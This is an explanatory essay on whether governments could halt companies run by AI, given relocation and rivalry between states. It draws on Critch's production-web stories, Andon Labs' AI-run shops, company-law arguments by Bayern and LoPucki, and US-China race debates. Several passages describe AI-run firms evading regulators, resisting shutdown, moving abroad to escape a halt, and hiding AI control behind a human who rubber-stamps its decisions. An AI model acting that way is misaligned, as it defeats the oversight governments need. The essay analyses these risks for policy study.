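# Whether any country could halt AI-run companies that can relocate, or that rival states would keep running

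## What halting an economy of AI-run companies would mean

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most of the business decisions and few or no people could intervene in time to change them. No large company is publicly known to work this way yet. Some people who study the risks of AI expect that many will, and that governments may one day want to stop them because they do harm or because nobody can follow what they do any longer. People disagree about whether a government could. Some argue that the firms would move to another country and that rival states would profit by letting them run. Others argue that a powerful state could keep its own firms from leaving, and still others that states could act together to stop them.

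### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives a detailed version of the pessimistic view. ("Multipolar" means that several AI-enabled powers exist instead of one.) Critch, an AI researcher, tells a set of short stories about an economy he calls the production web. In the basic story, technology companies start selling software that recommends more profitable decisions based on a firm's cash flows and communications. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that automate quickly gain ground on the rest and trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until as a group they need nothing from other companies. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier name for such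 a network, the "ascended economy".

Version 1c of Critch's story is the most relevant to governments. In the basic story, regulators lose track of the firms early because the firms abandon banks for digital currencies and leave no paper trail. In 1c, the banks automate themselves and keep pace with the firms, so governments can demand regular reports on what the firms spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, which raises their GDP and export revenue and gives their citizens more goods and services. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or lose significance. Later, some people ask officials to shut the production web down and return to an economy centred on humans. Governments find no way to do it short of civil war "against the production web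 companies and the people depending on them to survive". The shutdown never happens, and the firms eventually use up the land, water and air that people need.

In Critch's sequence, competition between countries explains why the strict states give up their rules, but the shutdown at the end fails because people have come to depend on the firms for their living. That dependence would also prevent a single world government from shutting the firms down. If the sequence is right, borders matter most in the years before this dependence sets in, when a government could still carry out a halt at home.

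Critch calls what drives the stories a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps going whichever actor drops out and whoever performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different moments, and the group still arrives. He expects a process of this kind to have a control loop behind it, meaning feedback that pushes events back on course after a disturbance. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce, which removes slower producers and rewards faster ones. The outcome is the same whether automated rivals replace the banks or the banks automate themselves.

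Critch concludes that shutting down one AI system or one company would not be enough. He writes about systems and companies, but his reasoning applies fairly directly to countries, since a state that halts alone is in the position of the distracted walker. More hopefully, Critch points out that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than just one person. He thinks the problem is tractable, and recommends lowering competitive pressure to a tolerable level and building more cooperative ways for the actors to deal with each other. He also cites policy research which found that industries have sometimes raced to the top on standards, or to the middle, and that competition will probably work differently in different industries.

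All of this is illustrative. The strength of story 1c depends on how many firms would move for looser rules and how far a strict country would fall behind, and Critch estimates neither. Whether such firms would turn against human interests is also disputed, but that is a separate question from who could stop them.

### How far AI runs companies now

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, according to figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used the same survey to calculate that the share had reached 40.7% among firms with 250 or more staff.

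Using AI is far from giving it control of a company, however. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That is higher than the earlier figure, but the sample and question were different. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, too little to suggest that they had handed over control of their firms. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and they predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three.

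The closest things to AI-run firms are small experiments, and the startup Andon Labs runs the best-documented ones. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. By September $60,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

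In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person, but conceded in a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) that "we had to remind her to act". Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. People at the lab told Luna to search its memory, then reviewed and carried out its recommendation. The lab, which legally employs the staff, says it would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. A clerk at the shop told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. By the definition above, the shop is not an AI-run firm, because people can intervene whenever they like and regularly do.

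A second Andon Labs trial, a Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, has done no better as a business. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't needed for anything on the menu. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, some of it on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café was still not profitable seven months after opening. Most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

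The two shops show that an AI agent can already open a business, with some human help, and deal with suppliers, officials and job applicants. They are still thin evidence about what AI can do in business, because there are only two, both are unprofitable, and they opened in April 2026 with models that newer ones have since overtaken. Andon Labs has released a research preview of Pion, an agent meant to run any company autonomously, and the startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). The competitive pressure Critch describes now also appears in management advice. Paul Cheek of the MIT Sloan School of Management argues in a new book that companies fall behind when they keep humans in decisions that AI can make more efficiently, according to MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works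 Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*.

### Stopping development and stopping operation

"Stopping AI" can refer to two different policies. A development halt stops or strictly limits the building of more capable AI systems. An operating halt stops existing AI systems from running companies. The slowdown proposals of 2026 are mostly about development, but the worried citizens of story 1c ask for an operating halt.

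Halting AI development would not stop AI-run companies from operating, because training a model and running it are separate activities. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which its holder can run as often as they like on any sufficiently powerful set of computers. A law against training the next model would not affect that file or the firms that already rely on it for their decisions. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the file, a government could not stop its use by ordering the developer to switch off its service, because other people hold copies.

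In Critch's fastest story, 1d, a fictional company called CoinMart releases open-source bargaining software on day 1. By day 30 developers have used it to launch five automated organisations that broker deals for a share of the profit, and by day 60 there are dozens. If a government had ordered CoinMart to stop development on day 31, the five organisations would have kept trading, and other developers could have kept launching more. Many of these organisations later start their own AI research, so even a development halt would have to reach well beyond recognised AI developers.

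If development were halted before any model could run a company competently, however, there would be little need for an operating halt, and the two shops suggest that models may not have reached that point yet. But a fixed model can still become a better manager if it gets better tools. Before opening its own shops, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom and lost money. The second phase upgraded the model and added inventory tools, customer records and payment links. The Next Web reports that revenue then improved and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the model and the tools changed at the same time, the result does not show how much each contributed, but a ban on new models would not prevent whatever improvement came from the tools.

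One difficulty specific to an operating halt is defining which companies it covers. Two in five large American firms use AI somewhere, and nobody proposes to close them all, so a law would have to distinguish firms that use AI from firms that AI runs. A company could try to avoid the halt by paying someone to approve every decision without reading it. The SFGate reporter who visited Luna's shop thought the humans there were already rubber-stamping decisions.

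### What a firm can move

The claim that AI-run firms would leave a country is hard to assess without specifying which parts of them would leave, because a firm's parts can be in different countries. A company has a legal charter, the registration under some state's law that lets it own property and sign contracts. It has money, including profits that it may book in a different country from the one where it earned them. An AI-run firm also depends on model weights and on compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centers) that runs them. It has customers, and it may have factories, shops or warehouses.

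Even the Stockholm café is spread out in this way. Its premises, seating permit, baristas and customers are in Sweden, while the model that manages it belongs to Google, an American company. Swedish officials could close the café in an afternoon, but that would not affect the model. If Google withdrew the model, the café would still work but would have no manager until Andon Labs connected another model. That should not take long, since Andon Labs already uses a competitor's model to run its San Francisco shop.

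Paper relocation means moving a firm's legal seat, ownership or booked profits to another country while its operations stay where they are. It takes lawyers and filings, and the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies controlled by algorithms could use it to pick whichever state's company law suited them. Physical relocation means moving the machines, computing or factories themselves, which is usually slower and more expensive. How much either protects a firm depends on how the government has written its halt. A firm can escape a rule that binds only companies registered in the country by changing its registration, but a rule that binds every data center and factory on the country's soil still covers a firm that has moved only on paper.

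Software blurs the distinction somewhat. A firm can copy model weights to another country while keeping the original, and it can rent computers there instead of shipping its own. The part of an AI-run firm that makes the decisions might therefore physically move quickly while its factories stayed behind, but only to a country with enough compute to rent. A firm cannot move its customers, and if it goes abroad and still wants to sell to them, it needs permission from the government it left.

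In story 1c, Critch does not specify which parts of the companies move when they come to "do business" in the countries with looser rules. GDP and export revenue can both rise through bookkeeping alone, but he adds that citizens there receive more goods and services, which suggests real production and therefore physical relocation.

### Firms that leave and states that refuse

Story 1c also treats as one two separate obstacles that a government attempting a halt would face. Firms may move abroad and resume the activity that the government stopped at home. Other states may also refuse to halt, so their own AI-run firms would keep growing even if no company relocated.

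A country could remove either obstacle and still face the other. If it could keep every firm, chip and factory on its soil, a unilateral halt, one imposed without the agreement of other states, would succeed completely at home. The country might still "fall behind in significance", as Critch describes, because its rivals would keep running their own AI-run companies. If those rivals had no wish to run such companies but would register anyone for a fee, the country would not risk falling behind them, but its firms might still escape the halt by moving abroad.

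A joint halt by several states would deal with both obstacles if every state kept to it, because firms would have nowhere to move and no rival state would keep running them. Some hold-outs, meaning states that refuse to join or that join and break the agreement, would be more dangerous than others. A hold-out with large data centers, spare electricity and its own factories could take in the firms that other states expel and compete with those states. A hold-out with only a company register could help firms move on paper but would have no machines to run them on.

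## The case that AI-run firms would leave any country that tried to stop them

The most developed argument that AI-run firms would escape a national halt comes from American company law. It began with the question of whether software could control a company with no person in charge, and grew into the claim that no government could regulate such companies because they could always switch to another government's law.

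### Software in control of a company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can already control a company in the United States. His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a common business form that can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Its owners, called members, can run it almost however they like, under rules they write into a private contract called the operating agreement.

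*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps for putting a company under software's control. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides, transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property the software needs, and then resigns. The company now has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal force to the software's decisions. The software therefore controls a company that has legal rights, though it has none itself.

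The resignation is the disputed step. Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) answers that the 90 days are only a default, which the operating agreement can change. Bayern also has a fallback in which two LLCs are each other's only member, so neither is ever without one.

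AI-run firms would still exist even if Scherer won this argument and companies without members disappeared. Everyone accepts that an LLC with one human member is legal, and Bayern points out that this person can leave every decision to software. He doubts that a court could distinguish a company that software controls from one whose human member has the formal power to intervene but never uses it. An AI-run firm can also have ordinary shareholders.

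Bayern's claim also needs only one willing state. Courts generally apply the law of the place that chartered a company to its internal organisation, a rule that American lawyers call the internal affairs doctrine. If one state lets software govern an LLC, other states will probably recognise it. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he said that regulators would find it very hard to prevent such companies because there are so many jurisdictions. He accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on.

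### Why LoPucki thinks states cannot regulate it

Bayern saw few dangers in this and favoured letting people experiment. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted the two-company version of the technique but was alarmed by it. He was writing about companies that no human controls, a narrower group than AI-run firms, and he expected them to do best at crime because nobody could jail them.

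He finds four weaknesses in company law:

- Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs.
- Companies can change the law that governs them quickly and easily.
- Governments, especially in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they charter.
- Governments compete to sell charters, so none of them can afford to be strict.

LoPucki tested the point about company types himself by forming a Delaware corporation whose founding document said it would have no board of directors and would be managed by an LLC. Delaware granted the charter, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as in good standing. He also surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States. Several required a human representative, but he thought only Switzerland and China gave that person a role beyond following instructions.

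How easily an AI-run firm can switch to another country's laws depends on three kinds of mobility. Algorithms move most easily, since anyone can copy them abroad. LoPucki concedes that governments might be able to control algorithms directly, but he assumes they won't, because assessing this would require technical analysis beyond the scope of his article. That is a large assumption, because the copies still need computing power to run.

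He concedes more about the second kind, assets and operations. A government can seize whatever a company leaves on its soil, so a company with a local factory remains under local rules in practice.

The third kind of mobility is relocating the legal entity itself on paper. A company can sell its assets to a new company abroad, merge into a foreign one, or in some places convert directly into one. Six of the eight jurisdictions offered companies at least one way to move both in and out, while Japan and China offered none. Delaware sold one-hour incorporation for $1,000 when LoPucki was writing.

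A company can also hedge by existing in several places at once. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithm-controlled companies. If a company had a copy in all ten, one copy would survive on average (10 × 0.1 = 1). If the ten decide independently, the chance that all of them pass the ban is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the company has a 65% chance of keeping a home somewhere. With fifty jurisdictions, that chance is over 99%. But if the governments act as a bloc, so that either all of them pass the ban or none does, the chance of keeping a home falls to 10% however many jurisdictions there are.

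LoPucki thinks jurisdictions will keep deciding separately whether to allow algorithmic control because they compete to sell charters. Charter sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A company can incorporate anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and keep the company law of the place that chartered it. A legislature that banned algorithmic control would therefore lose revenue and achieve little, because the companies it turned away would buy charters elsewhere and carry on. He concludes that such rules could not work until nearly all jurisdictions had adopted them, and that the small states that depend on charter fees would resist.

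His main evidence was the failure to make companies name the people who own or control them. The United States had agreed internationally to require this, to combat terrorism and money laundering, but a bill to start doing so had been stuck in Congress for nearly a decade. A 2016 forecast gave one version of the bill a 1% chance of passing.

### Company law since 2018

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 at first required a large share of American businesses to report their owners and controllers to the Treasury (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). But the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and will delete the data Americans had already filed (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Only certain companies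 formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026).

LoPucki was too pessimistic about Congress, but five years later the federal government had given up most of what the law achieved. That reversal supports his theory less than it seems to, because the Treasury said it wanted to spare small businesses a burden, which is different from competing for charters. Disclosure would also help less in stopping a firm from operating than in a criminal investigation. A register of owners shows who holds the shares, but an AI-run firm may have respectable shareholders who never make a decision.

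Several governments have created company forms with software in mind. Most are for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which are groups that hold assets in common and write some or all of their rules into programs on a blockchain. Wyoming has let a DAO register as an LLC managed by an algorithm since 2021, and the Marshall Islands has done so since 2022, according to UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026), a review for the United Nations body on trade law. Utah and Tennessee also have special forms for DAOs, according to *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* (2025). Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that a clinic at the school has explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO.

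These developments follow the direction LoPucki predicted but have not gone as far. UNCITRAL found that no jurisdiction has made DAOs a wholly autonomous kind of legal person. Wyoming allows management by algorithm only if people can update the program. It also refuses to register DAOs formed elsewhere, which counts somewhat against Bayern's expectation that one permissive state would be enough.

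The Marshall Islands is the more surprising case, because a race to the bottom should appear first in a small country that sells charters to foreigners. It requires every DAO to report its major owners each year or, if there are none, whoever actually controls it. Its registrar can dissolve a DAO that no natural person controls any longer. That rule would exclude LoPucki's companies, but it might not exclude an AI-run firm whose one human controller signs whatever the software proposes.

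### Production without workers

A company can change where it is chartered without moving its factories. The usual economic argument that production would leave too is that automation removes the workers who tie it to a place. A manufacturer that moves abroad today has to find or train people to run its machines, because most of its old staff will not come along. A factory that hardly needs staff can go wherever the electricity, land and rules are best.

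In *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, the Ulm University economist Kranz (2026) writes that production could become much more mobile if AI and robots automate much of the work in important industries. A country that taxes or regulates AI could then drive production towards countries with looser policies, which Kranz compares to tax competition between countries. He raises the idea briefly at the end of a paper on trade policy, gives no estimate, and stresses that such a future is far from certain.

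The argument is plausible but incomplete. An automated factory still needs power, suppliers, transport and expensive machines that are hard to ship. Automation also weakens one of the most common reasons for moving abroad, lower wages. It could make factories less mobile overall but more sensitive to differences in regulation, which is what matters for a halt. An AI-run factory would be especially sensitive to an operating halt because it might have no managers left to take over.

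AI developers may also be choosing countries by their rules. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by United Nations University in March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a developer who finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move the work to a country with fewer, and that avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive advantage. He doesn't name a developer that has moved for this reason. He is also writing about where companies build and test models, so his argument bears more on a halt to AI development than on a halt to AI-run firms.

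### A parts maker under an operating halt

Suppose a company makes brake parts. AI systems set its prices, buy its steel, schedule its machines and negotiate with carmakers. Thirty technicians maintain the machines, but none could take over those decisions. The company owns one factory, rents compute from a data center in the same country, and sells half its parts at home and half abroad. Its government then orders an operating halt, which requires people to make the main decisions of every business in the country.

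Within a day, the company could copy its model weights, designs and customer records to another country, and perhaps get a new charter there. If it rents its model from a foreign provider, as the Stockholm café does, the weights are already abroad. It could also send some of its cash, if no bank or official stopped the transfer.

The next steps might take about a month, though this would vary a lot. The company would need to rent enough compute abroad to run the model all day and transfer its patents and contracts to the new legal entity. Some contracts would need the other party's consent, and LoPucki himself notes that certain assets are slow or expensive to reassign. Carmakers might hesitate to sign with a supplier that had just left the country to avoid its law.

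Moving the factory would take years. The company would have to find a site, secure a power connection, order or ship heavy machines, and hire technicians. Carmakers would want to test brakes from the new plant before fitting them to cars.

After a month, the part of the company that makes decisions could be abroad with some money but no factory. If the halt covered factories as well as charters, the company could not legally run its old plant from there, but it could pay foreign factories with spare capacity to make its parts. Bayern described software that runs a chain of vending machines and pays people to install and stock them. A parts maker could buy manufacturing in much the same way, and production would then move abroad far sooner than the factory could.

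In the strongest version of the argument that AI-run firms would leave, the government stops AI from running the plant and might sell it to a company with human managers. But the government loses the profits and possibly much of the production, and the AI-run firm still exists. This outcome depends on a second country that has compute and factories for hire and is willing to let an AI-run firm use them.

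### What a foreign charter leaves unchanged

The main objection to the legal half of the argument is that a charter settles only a company's internal rules, such as who votes and who may manage. The company must still obey the law wherever it makes and sells things. A factory in Ohio has to follow Ohio's fire code even if a Delaware corporation owns it. Bayern agrees that a company controlled by software would still face regulatory prohibitions like any other. LoPucki also agrees, and names two ways a state can reach a foreign company. It can apply its rules to conduct abroad and enforce them against the company's local assets, or it can make obedience a condition of doing business in its territory.

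LoPucki replies that states have these powers but rarely use them against companies with foreign charters. American states usually require such a company only to identify itself, appoint a local agent to receive legal papers, and pay a fee. European countries have less choice. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain and planned to operate entirely in Denmark, even though the arrangement avoided Denmark's minimum capital rule. California, India and Japan do apply some of their own company law to foreign companies based mainly in their territory. LoPucki thinks these rules don't solve the main problem, because the chartering state still decides what a company must reveal about who controls it. A government will struggle to halt AI-run companies if it cannot tell which ones they are.

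The reply is good against a halt written as company law, such as a rule that every company must have human directors, but much weaker against one that regulates how companies operate. The Danish case was about the capital a company needs when it is formed, not about how anyone may run a factory. AI control is also easier to detect at a physical site, because officials can walk into the brake factory and ask who sets the production schedule. They would learn much less about an online trading company with no premises, no local staff and an overseas charter, and LoPucki's argument applies best to companies of that kind.

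LoPucki observes that a company under human control escapes a government's reach only if the human moves as well, whereas an algorithm can start again elsewhere and dissolve the company it left behind. Most AI-run firms would presumably have human shareholders, many of them living in the country that ordered the halt, where a court could fine or jail them. An ordinary AI-run firm would therefore be less mobile than the algorithm-controlled companies LoPucki had in mind. But a government might not use these powers to block a departure, and firms can discourage it from trying by threatening to leave.

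### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

OpenAI publicly threatened to leave the European Union in May 2023, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reuters that the current draft would be "over-regulating". "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

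The threat looks like bargaining. Altman had also said he'd heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, answered that legislators would not let American companies blackmail them. The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023) commented that OpenAI had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. The EU later passed the Act.

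Altman was threatening to withdraw a service from a foreign market, not to move a company out of its home country. If OpenAI had left, Europe would have lost ChatGPT, but no factory or data center would have had to move. His retreat still illustrates how a large market can hold a company in place. But the AI Act left OpenAI with a European business worth keeping. An operating halt would leave the parts maker with no business to keep, at least under AI management, so its threat to leave would be easier to believe.

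## The case that halting alone hands the advantage to rival states

A government that could keep every AI-run firm at home might still decide against a halt, because other governments would let their own firms carry on. People who make this argument believe that AI will determine how rich and how well armed a country is. In their view, a state that stopped while its rivals continued would become poorer and less secure, and would lose its influence over how the rest of the world uses AI. It would also still face the danger that made it stop, because its rivals' AI would still be running.

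### How AI turns into national power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why AI would matter so much to states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They start from the premise that no authority above states protects them, so each must maintain its own strength. Wealth and population used to determine a country's influence. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country can turn capital into labour by running more of them, and its power then depends on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has.

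Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that advanced AI might produce a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's infrastructure, or locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power needs to retaliate. A state that could locate those forces might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. They also think that any state that lost control of its AI would endanger all the others, so a halt in one country would leave much of the danger in place. They conclude that voluntary pauses by industry cannot end the race.

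The political scientist James Fearon is less worried about the military risk, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that halted could still deter an attack even if it fell behind economically.

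Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend a sprint to superintelligence either, because they expect that a state seeking sole control of it would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already restrains the leading powers. Their theory weakens the case against halting development unilaterally, because a state that stopped its own project could still threaten to sabotage everyone else's.

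Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a related argument about China by describing two possible versions of that year. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted AI in its economy and army faster than the United States has.

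Anthropic also thinks a close race would make AI less safe. Companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would be reluctant to regulate. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The essay is about keeping a lead and does not propose or reject a halt, but by its reasoning, a country that stopped alone would make the second scenario more likely. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese labs it wants to cut off from American chips and models.

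### Washington's position

The US government has adopted much of this view. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" in its title. Its introduction, quoted by Asia Times, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Trump said he worried about giving up America's edge over China, and argued that winning would help deal with the risks.

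Officials and companies disagree about how large that edge is. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put it at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he is right, a halt of less than a year by American labs would let China catch up.

That calculation assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace without American help, but Anthropic's own account suggests otherwise. Anthropic attributes their closeness to American labs partly to talent, but also to distillation, smuggled chips and rented data centers outside China. If American labs stopped releasing better models, Chinese labs would have nothing new to distill and might slow down too. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The more Chinese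 labs depend on American technology, the longer the United States could pause development before losing its lead.

### Opposing any halt, or only a halt alone

Many people who reject a unilateral halt would like a joint one. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The economist Christian Catalini objected, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported his question among several criticisms of the statement.

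The signatories had largely conceded his point. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, according to the full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, and did not call for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each fears being the only one to do so.

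Anthropic also belongs in this group. It endorsed the July statement, and Amodei wrote in September that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. In the same essay, he asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Anthropic believes talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. Beijing's reaction suggests the measures needed for that lead could make the talks harder.

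Trump went further and opposed a joint slowdown. After a three-day summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, he said the United States should not cooperate with China on AI because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also compared the fears about AI to various "hoaxes". The worry that China would carry on cannot justify opposing a joint halt, because a joint halt that worked would stop China too. Opposing one requires another reason, such as doubting the danger or expecting China to cheat, and Trump's reasons were that the danger was overblown and that America was ahead.

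Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told Fox News that companies worried about their own technology should "just stop" without being forced to. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) carried his remarks in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). His advice is hard to reconcile with the administration's fear of a unilateral halt. If a single company stopped, the country would lose little, because its American competitors would continue. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement, and if every worried company stopped, the result might come close to a unilateral halt. Kratsios also said that talks with China about avoiding shared risks were important, so the administration's position is less uniform than Trump's remarks suggest.

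### Who gains from the story of a race

Critics reply that the race is partly a story told by people who profit from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has written about the rhetoric of the AI race, calls the idea of a race to decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives a history of how companies have used it:

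- In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors.
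- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which claimed that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead.
- In January 2025 Wang, one of the three men behind *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". His company had won a $249 million defense contract in 2022.

A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

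These examples are good evidence that companies exaggerate the threat from China when it suits them. They do not show that the threat is false, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn about it are sincere. The idea that America must beat China also has support well beyond the companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who both expressed it at the same hearing. The critics have their own commitments. Transformer's main funder is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic.

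Some critics are more worried that belief in a race will create one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a Cambridge University essay collection that makes this argument. In a small example reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan's talk of global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

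Rendall and colleagues think a race would be dangerous even for the country in front. The rival might overtake it, fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, or humans might lose control of the winning AI. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking China into a race. They therefore think a country can do something useful before its rivals agree to join.

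### What China appears to want

The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its plans since then have concentrated on using the technology. The AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government does mention general artificial intelligence, but only to say that the country will "explore" its development paths. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

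China's spending also suggests that it is not racing to AGI. Anthropic estimates that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centers, according to an analyst quoted by Transformer. Zhipu, a Chinese lab that says it is pursuing AGI, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state racing to AGI would probably need to do.

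But China's low spending on AGI is weak evidence of low ambition, because China cannot buy enough advanced chips. It might spend much more if it had them, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

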